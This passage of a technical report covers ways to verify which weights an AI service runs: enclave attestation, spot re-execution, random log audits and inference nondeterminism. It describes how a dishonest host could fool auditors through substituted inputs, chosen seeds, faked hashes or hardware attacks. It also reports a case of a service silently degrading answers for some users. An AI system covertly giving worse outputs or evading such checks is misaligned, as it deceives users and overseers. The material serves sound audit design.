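Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, make this possible. An enclave is a region of a computer that the hardware seals off from everything else on the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the operating system and the cloud company's management software can't read or alter what runs inside. Intel and AMD build enclaves into some processors, Nvidia builds them into some AI chips, and Amazon rents out its own version, Nitro Enclaves.

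### From a chip's key to a hash of the weights

Remote attestation is the procedure by which an enclave proves to somebody elsewhere what it is running. For an AI model it could go as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for it, so that anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and the program loaded into it. This hash, m, is the measurement.
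3. The program loads the weights and computes their hash, h.
4. The auditor sends a nonce, n, a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip signs m, h and n together and returns the signed report.

Bicakci lists three checks for the recipient: that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the measurement belongs to an approved program, and that the nonce is the one just sent. An auditor would also check that h equals the registered value.

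Suppose a host serves the toy model with w = 0.49 instead of the registered 0.5. If it runs the approved program, h is the hash of 0.49 and the fourth check fails. If it rewrites the program to put the hash of 0.5 in the report, m changes. If it sends an old report from when it served 0.5, the nonce is wrong.

The value of h is only as reliable as the program that computed it. The basic attestation in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) is a signature over the nonce and a hash of the code, and does not cover the weights. The program has to add h itself, and a badly written program could add any number. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measurement m. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the enclave's software and build scripts so that anyone can do this.

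A machine that never answers users could still produce a correct report, just as a host can keep the registered checkpoint on a spare disk. To rule this out, the program creates an encryption key pair inside the enclave and includes the public key in the signed report. Users encrypt their prompts with that key. Only the enclave that the auditor checked can decrypt them, so the answers have to come from it.

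### Comparing two hashes inside an enclave

If the registered hash is public, the auditor can simply read h and compare. If the parties want to keep their hashes secret, they can have a second enclave make the comparison. Duddu and He describe the general arrangement, in which parties who trust neither each other nor the server send encrypted inputs to one enclave and get back only the agreed output. They use it to run language models on private documents, but an equality test needs much less:

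1. The comparison enclave creates a key pair and issues an attestation report containing the public key. The registry and the host both check that it runs the agreed program.
2. The registry encrypts its hash, x, with that key and sends it.
3. The serving enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and sends the result, y, in the same encrypted form, along with its own attestation report covering y.
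4. The comparison enclave checks this report, compares x with y, and signs "match" or "no match" together with the registry's nonce.

Only one bit comes out. The blinding and zero-knowledge proofs of the socialist millionaires' protocol are unnecessary because the hardware does the hiding.

The third step prevents input substitution. The value y comes from the program that loaded the weights, so the host can't choose it and only carries a sealed message. To cheat, the host would have to defeat the hardware or find a flaw in one of the two programs.

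The parties still need a limit on repeated guesses. The program can count the attempts, but an enclave like Amazon's has no permanent storage, so it loses the count when it restarts. The parties should therefore keep the count in a log outside the enclave.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues put most of these pieces together in June 2025. Their design, Attestable Audits, has three stages:

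- **Preparation.** An enclave quantizes the developer's encrypted model and signs a derivation record for it.
- **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It releases a single overall score, and signs a record tying that score to the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.
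- **Use.** A new enclave downloads the records and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash differs from the recorded one. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

Each user gets a fresh enclave with empty memory, so users cannot find prompts from earlier sessions. If a model with a good safety score gives a dangerous answer, the user can take the signed record to a regulator as evidence against the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

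The prototype ran the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's enclaves, which have no access to a GPU. Besides taking the exam and the test for toxic replies, it summarised news articles. Its summaries scored 0.47 for similarity to reference summaries, compared with 0.58 for the 16-bit model on a GPU. The prototype's main drawback was that it ran slowly.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
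|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes nearly three minutes. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU.

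Isolation accounts for little of this overhead. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary program. The cost per token roughly doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine, with some cores left for the host system. The rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with enclave support, but they haven't built that version.

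The design doesn't stop a user from extracting information about the model through chosen prompts, and it doesn't cover attacks that only shut the service down. Memory was a constant problem. Files built into the enclave's starting software can take up several times their own size in memory, so the enclave has to receive the model after it starts, which took up to two minutes.

### Re-executing parts of the computation

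*Trusting What You Cannot See*, published in March 2026, describes AFTUNE, a system that avoids the speed and memory problems by running the model on ordinary GPUs and using an enclave only for spot checks afterwards. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. While answering a request, the host saves the intermediate values that pass from one block to the next and sends the client their hashes. The client then picks a block to check. The enclave loads that block's weights and saved values, confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the arithmetic, and compares the result with the saved output, allowing a small difference for rounding. The enclave sends the client only the verdict, so the weights stay secret.

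A two-block model shows why this works. The first block multiplies its input by 0.5 and the second multiplies by 3, so an input of 4 becomes 2 and then 6. A host that secretly uses 0.49 in the first block gets 1.96 and then 5.88. If it saves 1.96 as the middle value, the first block fails the check, because the registered weight gives 2. If it saves 2 instead, the second block fails, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 5.88. Whichever middle value the host saves, at least one block fails.

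The host must commit to the hashes before it learns which block the client will check. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which make eight blocks of four. If a host falsifies one block in every answer, a single random check has a 1 in 8 chance of finding it, and checks on 20 answers have a 93% chance of finding at least one. A host that substitutes a cheaper model is easier to catch, because it can't produce correct values for most of the blocks without running most of the real model.

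The paper measured the cost on two language models, with an enclave limited to 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Model and block size | Added delay | Stored per request | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 layers | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B, 1 layer | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 layers | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

These delays are far smaller than the slowdown in Attestable Audits, but the records need a lot of storage. Even at the lowest figure in the table, a service with a million requests a day would have to store about 840 gigabytes daily, so the two sides would need to agree on when the host may delete old records.

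AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning, by saving weights and intermediate values at intervals during training. This slowed the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B by 18 to 36%, depending on the block size, and took 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples. The resulting chain of hashes links the original checkpoint to the fine-tuned one, so it could serve as a registered derivation for a change that would take too much computation for a registry to repeat in full.

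The weakest point is numerical precision. With bfloat16, the rounding differences between the GPU and the enclave were sometimes as large as the deliberate changes needed to alter a model's answer, so a dishonest host could disguise such changes as rounding differences. The paper recommends 32-bit numbers as a minimum for checking answers, since they made the rounding differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. However, 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory. The experiments used bfloat16 by default and did not report separate delays for 32-bit operation. The paper adds that a host would rarely have time to work out a suitable change before the user expected a reply, but treats this as a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee.

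### Trust in the manufacturer

All these methods require trusting the company that makes the chip. If it signed a certificate for a fake chip, or if someone stole its keys, a host could obtain reports that pass verification for weights it wasn't running. The Attestable Audits prototype relies on Amazon for both the hardware and the data centre, which is a weakness if Amazon is also the host being inspected.

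Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the vendor it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce but increases the risk of a leak, since every enclave holds the secret data and an attacker has to break only one. The tradeoff is worthwhile for comparing two hashes, because a leak would reveal only a fingerprint, but it is much less attractive for serving a secret model.

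### Physical attacks

Enclaves mainly protect a customer's data from other software on a rented machine, but in an audit the suspect may own the building that houses the machine. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server interferes with its memory and defeats the enclave's protection. If a host used such an attack to extract a chip's signing key, it could sign a report for any weights it chose. Input substitution would then be possible again, and the false value would carry the manufacturer's signature.

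Because the measurement covers the firmware, auditors can reject machines that lack a security update, although an update can't fix every hardware flaw. *AViD Workshop 2026* also mentions enclosures that prevent or record tampering. But it considers attestation from inside an adversary's data centre insufficient on its own against a well-resourced state, and recommends adding outside measurements such as power consumption. Attestation is stronger evidence in a commercial audit, because a company has fewer resources than a state and more to fear from whistleblowers.

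Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an early design for protecting weights and users' data, leaves physical security to the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power. An auditor could accept this if those companies were independent of Anthropic and had no reason to help it cheat. But Anthropic (2026) says in the October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it is building more data centres of its own. At those sites, someone other than Anthropic would have to guard or inspect the machines.

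### Models that don't fit

In November 2024, Nvidia's enclave mode for its H100 chip worked only with a single GPU, according to Scher and Thiergart. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and in May 2026 the AViD summary still described current enclaves as unsuitable for them.

AFTUNE addresses this by having its enclave hold only one block at a time. Anthropic's design instead keeps most of the serving software outside the protected environment. Inside it, a small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. A separate key server releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report shows that it is running the approved loader. The loader runs only code that Anthropic's build system has signed after review by several engineers.

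Not all AI chips support enclaves, so the arithmetic may run on unprotected hardware. Anthropic also runs the approval process itself, which is fine for keeping out intruders but gives an auditor little assurance about Anthropic. The company says it is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. An auditor with a key server could withhold the key from any machine that hadn't loaded an approved program.

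### Changes after the measurement

A fresh nonce proves that the signature is new, but the measurement may be weeks old. If the approved program can load an adapter or overwrite weights while running, the host can change the model without changing the reported measurement. The auditor should approve only programs that can do neither, so that any update to the weights requires a restart and a new measurement.

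The program also has to account for everything else that affects the answer. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable disclosed that the service would silently make its answers worse if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop advanced language models. The methods included altering prompts, adding small sets of weights, and applying steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's intermediate values to push its behaviour in some direction. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system so that it visibly sends such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

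An attestation covering only the main weights would have matched under the original policy, even while the company was deliberately giving some users worse answers. Forethought points out that a company could apply such changes to a tiny share of users, or even one person, without telling anyone. The measurement therefore needs to cover a full manifest, including the rules that trigger a change. AFTUNE would catch a steering vector if the client checked the affected block and the change was larger than the rounding allowance. It would catch an altered prompt only if the client knew what the full prompt should be.

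### Servers left out of the report

A host with 1,000 servers can have 100 of them attested and run a different model on the rest. Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to verify that an inspector knows about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres, or encrypting them so that only certain chips can use them. Neither measure would stop a developer from serving a different, cheaper model elsewhere.

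The problem is easier for users, who need evidence only about the server that answered them, not a list of every server. If their software encrypts each prompt for an attested enclave and rejects any reply without a valid record, a server outside the scheme can't read the prompt or return a reply that the software will accept.

The request has to stay encrypted until it reaches the enclave. In Anthropic's design, however, a separate API server first decrypts the request, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again. An unmeasured API server could send the request to another model or add a hidden instruction, so that server needs attestation too. Users who reach the model through an ordinary website would also have to trust the site's software to check the attestation.

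### Readiness in late 2026

In a November 2024 report, posted as a preprint in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that enclaves would be able to prove that the same model ran in training, evaluation and deployment in one to four years. They doubted the security of existing chips, but called the technology "very close" to ready for production and considered the problem solved in principle. Counted from June 2025, their estimate falls between June 2026 and June 2029.

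As of December 2026, the estimate looks about right for models that fit in an enclave. Duddu and He report that the major clouds now offer enclaves with GPU support, and Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, serving software and system prompt it has approved. The technology isn't ready for the largest models, or for cases where the host is willing to attack its own hardware.

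Anthropic has gone furthest towards checking a leading model in daily use. On April 2, 2026, it set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by September 30. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own ends. Tying each output to a specific set of weights would expose the change.

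Anthropic reported in its October roadmap update that it had met the goal. The prototype runs on the live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault. It has renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it believes there are several ways to get high assurance and the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

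The update doesn't explain how the prototype makes its check or give outsiders a way to repeat it. Neither is needed for the stated purpose of detecting intruders, since Anthropic has no reason to deceive itself. An auditor would need more, because a signature made with a key that Anthropic controls shows only that Anthropic stands behind an answer. The company could put the same signature on the output of any model.

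## Why the same weights give different outputs, and when exact recomputation works

An auditor who can't rely on the host's chips or signatures can instead audit logged answers at random, so that the comparison covers work the host has already done. The host gives the auditor hashes of its log in advance. Someone later reruns a random sample of the requests on the registered checkpoint and compares the results with the log.

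The log must contain what users received, or the host could send users one model's answers and log another's. Users can check this by hashing their own copies. In MIRI's draft design for treaties between rival states, optical splitters instead copy the traffic leaving the AI servers, and simple devices hash it and send only the hashes outside.

### How many checks are enough

If 1% of the logged answers came from another model, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 99% takes 459 checks, because the chance that they all miss is 0.99^459, or 0.992%. The total number of answers doesn't matter, so a service with a billion answers a day needs no more checks than one with a million.

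The auditor needs more checks to catch rarer substitutions, such as 4,603 if the host uses another model for 0.1% of answers. If the host does so for one answer in a million, 459 checks have only about a 0.05% chance of finding a substituted answer. Random sampling therefore works well against a host that substitutes a cheaper model to save money but poorly against one that targets a single person, although that person could ask the auditor to check the answers they received.

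### Who repeats the work

An escrow agent with a copy of the checkpoint could rerun the requests, but it would see the users' prompts. If no outsider may see the weights or the prompts, the requests have to be rerun somewhere that neither side can use to cheat or steal.

MIRI's draft proposes a small isolated facility, possibly no more than three server racks, inside the developer's data centre. It contains at least three sets of machines from different suppliers, including one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each set receives the same logged requests and the same weights and repeats the computation, and the sets then compare verdicts. Nothing leaves the facility unless the verdicts match, and even then the verifier normally learns only which hashes passed. A disagreement triggers an investigation. Because a malicious machine could signal one bit of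 secret information by failing on purpose, the developer and verifier also agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

AI chips are too complex for either side to inspect completely. The draft therefore has a small, simple device send the inputs, but not the developer's logged answer, to a fast machine. The simple device then compares the machine's answer with the logged one. Without the logged answer, a compromised fast machine can't fake a match.

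Nobody has built the full system, and a commercial audit could work with only part of it. In *EigenAI* (2026), for example, a model's operator puts down a deposit and publishes a signed receipt for each answer. If someone challenges an answer, verifiers repeat the computation inside enclaves. The operator has to run everything on one type of GPU, because another type might give a different answer.

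### Why exact comparison fails

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.

A host could get either total by honestly adding the same three numbers. But 1000 and 1010 have unrelated hashes, so an auditor comparing hashes would see a mismatch, just as if the host had used different weights.

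Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with only eight numbers, whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Most of these errors are too small to affect the text. At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest score, so rounding matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such case. At the 280th step of an answer, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and another token overtook it.

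Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. Many answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

### What changes the order of addition

GPUs have many cores working at once. A small program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and divides the additions among the cores. The server also saves time by processing requests from many users as a batch.

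With a large batch, each core can compute one request's sums in order. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel often splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. In the three-digit example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1000. If one core takes the 1000 and another adds the two 4s, the combined total is 1010. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A kernel has batch invariance if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

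Thinking Machines considers changing batch sizes the main reason that AI services give inconsistent answers at temperature 0. Language models rarely need atomic additions to produce an answer, although these had been a common explanation for the inconsistency. In atomic addition, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so tiny differences in timing can change the order of the additions, and the same program can give different results for the same input. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit every time.

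Outputs also depend on the type of chip. Nvidia's GPUs do most of their multiplication in units called tensor cores, which round differently from one generation to the next in ways Nvidia doesn't document. Software adds further variation when it times several versions of a kernel on the local chip and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of GPU. It selected the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the selection for 1 of the 9.

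### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large public model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in 8.

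No answer made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two randomly chosen runs would have matched at most 7.8% of the time. An auditor comparing exact texts would therefore have accused an honest host more than 90% of the time.

The company then replaced the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization (which rescales intermediate values) with batch-invariant versions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software. Some later work quotes a performance loss of about 20%, but the original post gives that figure only for matrix multiplication.

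### Recording the conditions instead

A host may not need to change its kernels. If the order of addition depends only on known conditions, the host can record them and the auditor can recreate them. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested this idea for MIRI in June 2026 on rented Nvidia GPUs, using unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models. Most of the prompts were about 10,000 tokens long.

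Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Two A100 chips rented from different companies gave identical results. So did an H100 and an H200, which share a design generation, but an A100 and an H100 did not.

The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any of the experiments. Only their number mattered, so the host could record just the batch size for each step. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, but it still affected how the model generated the answer. Some software updates changed nothing, but updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

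The exception was a group of kernels that unpack weights stored as small integers. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has 4-bit weights, was the only model whose results were not repeatable. Cankaya reproduced the fault in a quantized copy of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which gave consistent results with one unpacking kernel and inconsistent results with another that used atomic additions. Hosts can avoid the problem by choosing the first kernel.

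Cankaya found no other source of true randomness, but in November 2026 Qi and colleagues reported that the default attention kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library gave different answers to the same prompt on an H100 processing one request at a time. Switching the kernel off made the answers identical. The team didn't establish the cause, which may also be atomic addition. A host should therefore check that its software reproduces its own outputs before it promises exact records.

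### Imitating one chip on another

Keeping a copy of every chip the host uses would be expensive for an auditor. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, including every rounding step. For example, it reproduces how an A100's tensor core adds eight products to a running total at once. The core lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window, and adds the rest as whole numbers.

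GPUs also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials. To reproduce these, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the chip and saved the results for one function in a 4-gigabyte table. A separate catalogue lists which kernel Nvidia's software uses for each matrix shape.

The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model. Each of its layers has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The program reproduced the feed-forward block exactly on four types of GPU. In the attention block, it got all 71 million values right for a 4,000-token prompt. A run through the whole model on an A100 also matched. The main failure was on the H100 with a 100-token prompt, where 37.9% of the results of one multiplication were wrong. Nvidia's software had used a proprietary kernel that the program didn't cover. The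 problem didn't occur at 250 tokens and above.

The program covers only Nvidia chips, so it would leave out much of a service like Anthropic's, which runs on three families of chips. Cankaya expects the method to transfer to other hardware, and other researchers have already measured how some AMD chips round numbers.

Imitating the rounding is slow, but checking only a random sample of requests limits the computation needed. Suppose the auditor checks 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy, and that imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the estimate is 275 processors before the tenfold increase, assuming they run at full speed. At the 60% efficiency used for the smaller estimate,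 the number is about 460, or 4,600 with the increase, well above the paper's overall estimate of "tens to hundreds".

According to the paper, checking 3,200 requests gives a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records. But the calculation takes those requests from only 50 batches of 64. A server normally runs a whole batch on one model, so a substitute model's answers would come in groups of 64, and checking 50 batches would have only about a 5% chance of finding such a group. The auditor should pick each request from a different batch. This shouldn't take much more computation with the imitation program, which can reproduce one request's additions without processing the rest of its batch.

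### Keeping the order fixed

A host that uses batch-invariant kernels doesn't have to record batch sizes, and these kernels have become faster since 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using them throughout training and serving. DeepSeek wrote two kernels for attention. One handles each text on a single core, and the other spreads a text over several cores to save time, but both add the numbers in the same order. According to the report, they add negligible overhead when the model generates answers, and the new matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

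Cankaya points out that if results don't depend on batch size, an inspector can't use rounding errors to detect extra requests that a host has secretly added to a batch. This is a disadvantage when enforcing a treaty that limits what data centres may compute, but not for an auditor who only wants to know which model answered.

Making outputs consistent slows widely available software more. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, another popular serving program, processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. The mode also slows every request in the batch, so turning it on for just one of 11 running requests cut the total speed by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

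Their own system, LLM-42, uses the ordinary fast kernels and corrects the results afterwards:

1. The server writes a group of tokens, for example 64, in the normal way.
2. It runs the group through the model again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the second run, and discards the rest.
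4. It continues from the corrected text, using the attention cache from the second run.

Disagreements are rare enough for this to work well. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 redid about 11% of tokens in the worst of eight workloads and less than 3% in the other seven. When only one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, it produced 911 tokens per second, close to the normal 931.

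An audit can't benefit from that last result. A host that makes only some requests repeatable knows which ones the auditor could check, so it can use the registered checkpoint for those and a cheaper model for the others. Every request therefore has to be repeatable. Even under that requirement, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads.

Qi and colleagues keep the shape of the batch constant instead. Their system, BlockLock, pads each prompt to one of a few standard lengths and always processes the same number of requests together. When the other requests changed, answers stayed the same 53% of the time with ordinary padding and every time with BlockLock. One version took 0.5 to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. The guarantee applies only within one chosen batch size, so the auditor has to use the same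 size as the host.

### Beyond the batch

Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in several chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference more strictly. For a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler must always produce identical scores for every possible next token, however the server organises the work.

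They tested existing software against this definition by varying the batch, the chunks, the reuse of stored results, and whether the model processed tokens together or one at a time. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched exactly for two small public models. FA3 and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
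| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mode that works perfectly for one model can fail for another. Part of the reason is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby text, and the FA3 kernel chooses how to handle those layers based on the longest text in the batch.

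Vosti, a serving program by Qin and colleagues, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof, with about 65,000 lines for the main program alone, shows that scheduling and stored results can't change the scores if the compiler and the GPU work as expected. Vosti generates answers 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than either program's default mode. It runs on a single GPU and isn't guaranteed to produce the same outputs on different types of chip. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would count as deterministic, so repeatability doesn't show that a result is correct.

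A host has to generate an answer one token at a time, but an auditor already has the whole answer and could feed it through the model all at once. According to Gond and colleagues, this is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient. But in the test that compared processing tokens together and singly, default vLLM gave identical results both ways at only 53 of 384 positions for Llama and 5 of 384 for Gemma. An auditor who wants an exact match from ordinary software therefore has to repeat the slower token-by-token process.

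Cooper and colleagues address the differences between chips with kernels that avoid tensor cores, use only basic arithmetic instructions that follow a public standard, and always add in the same order. With these kernels, the matrix multiplications in a model's main layers gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Attention and a few other steps still use ordinary kernels, so the method doesn't guarantee that whole answers will match. The method runs 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that does all its arithmetic in 32 bits.

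### What the host has to record

The first five rows of the table come from Cankaya's list of what an auditor needs to reproduce the model's arithmetic. The remaining rows cover other differences between runs and how tokens are chosen.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Chip model | Chip generations round differently |
| Weights in the format used for serving | Quantization changes the numbers |
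| How the host divides the model among chips | It affects which partial sums the chips add together |
| Software versions and custom kernels | An update can change the order of addition |
| Batch size at every step | It affects which kernel runs |
| Position in the batch, for some multi-chip set-ups | Different positions can get different orders of addition |
| Prompt chunks and reused results | They can change the rounding |
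| The full prompt, including hidden text | The model has to receive the same input |
| Temperature, cutoffs and random seed | They determine which token the software picks |

When several chips share a model, they often add up their partial results by passing them around in a ring. According to Gond and colleagues, the order of addition in this method depends on a request's position in the batch. Cankaya tested different batch sizes but always checked the first request in the batch, so those tests wouldn't have revealed an effect of position.

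Hidden text in a prompt can also mislead an auditor. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the GPUs different prompts. The resulting differences, of up to 37.6%, appeared to come from the GPUs themselves.

For custom kernels, the host has to keep the program itself. Developers increasingly have AI agents write kernels, and usually test these kernels only for speed and for whether their results are close enough to a reference. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that 19 of the 83 published AI-written batch-processing kernels they examined gave batch-dependent results.

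Random sampling is repeatable if the software generates its random numbers from a recorded seed, as SGLang can. The host shouldn't be free to choose the seed, because it could try thousands and keep one that makes the registered checkpoint give the answer the host wants. An agreed rule could derive the seed from the request instead.

Cankaya suggests that the host store only a hash of one set of intermediate values from near the end of the computation, such as the last layer's output for the final token. Almost any change to the weights would change the hash. The auditor's facility recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, so the check is again an equality test on two short values. A secure protocol would add nothing here, because the facility already sees both.

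The facility must check the tokens as well as the hash. Otherwise, a host could generate an answer with a model that needs less compute, run the text through the registered checkpoint, and log a genuine hash for an answer that the checkpoint would not have given.

### Models that choose between experts

Most leading models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If the experts just above and below the cutoff score 0.731 and 0.730, a rounding difference in the third digit can change which one the router picks. The token then goes through different weights, which turns a tiny error into a large one. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as a cause of unstable training.

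Evidence about the size of the effect in deployed models is limited. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran the same prompts alongside different batches. One expert model, gpt-oss-20b, gave an average of 3.8 different answers, and another expert model gave 2. Two ordinary models gave 1 and 2. The models differed in size and other respects, and the experiment didn't record which experts the routers chose. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) kept the experts and their outputs fixed, changed only the order in which the software added those outputs together, and found that this alone could affect the text that followed.

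Training magnifies these differences. In *MoE Pretraining* (2026), changing how chips shared the work altered the finished model about 80% as much as starting from a new random seed, though it didn't make the model better or worse. An auditor therefore can't confirm where a checkpoint came from by repeating its training on a different arrangement of chips.

Exact replay avoids the problem in principle, because a near-tie resolves the same way when every bit matches. Cankaya found that several mixture-of-experts models gave exactly the same results on repeated runs in vLLM, even with about 120,000 tokens of text. The imitation program doesn't handle experts yet, but Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic when reading the code of one such model. DeepSeek's kernels show that batch invariance is possible for a very large mixture-of-experts model.

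Recording the batch size may not be enough. The number of tokens that reach each expert depends on what the other users wrote, and this could change which kernel the software chooses for that expert. Qin and colleagues note that some designs limit how many tokens each expert can receive, so other people's requests can affect where a token goes. Saving whole batches, which Cankaya offers as an alternative to recording their size, is safest, but to check one answer the facility would have to process the private prompts of everyone else in the batch. Doing all the arithmetic in integers would make the routing identical on any machine, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) demonstrates, but the host would have to replace its serving software.

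## Comparing outputs within a tolerance

Exact comparison isn't possible if a host uses several kinds of chip or doesn't record enough about each run. The auditor then has to judge whether a difference is small enough to come from rounding, and someone has to set the tolerance.

### Scoring one token at a time

Comparing whole texts is too strict, since one changed token changes the rest of the answer. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues presented in November 2025, avoids this problem by feeding the host's answer into the auditor's copy of the registered checkpoint. At each position, the auditor computes which token the checkpoint would have produced next, given the host's text so far. An early difference therefore doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

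The host and the auditor must share the random seed. Most serving programs choose a token by adding random "Gumbel noise" to every candidate's score. For each candidate, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes

g = −ln(−ln u),

multiplies g by the temperature, and adds the result to the score. The candidate with the highest total wins. This procedure picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same noise, so only a difference in the scores can change the winner.

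Suppose the text so far is "The sky was", the temperature is 1, and the auditor's copy gives these figures:

| Candidate | Score | u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
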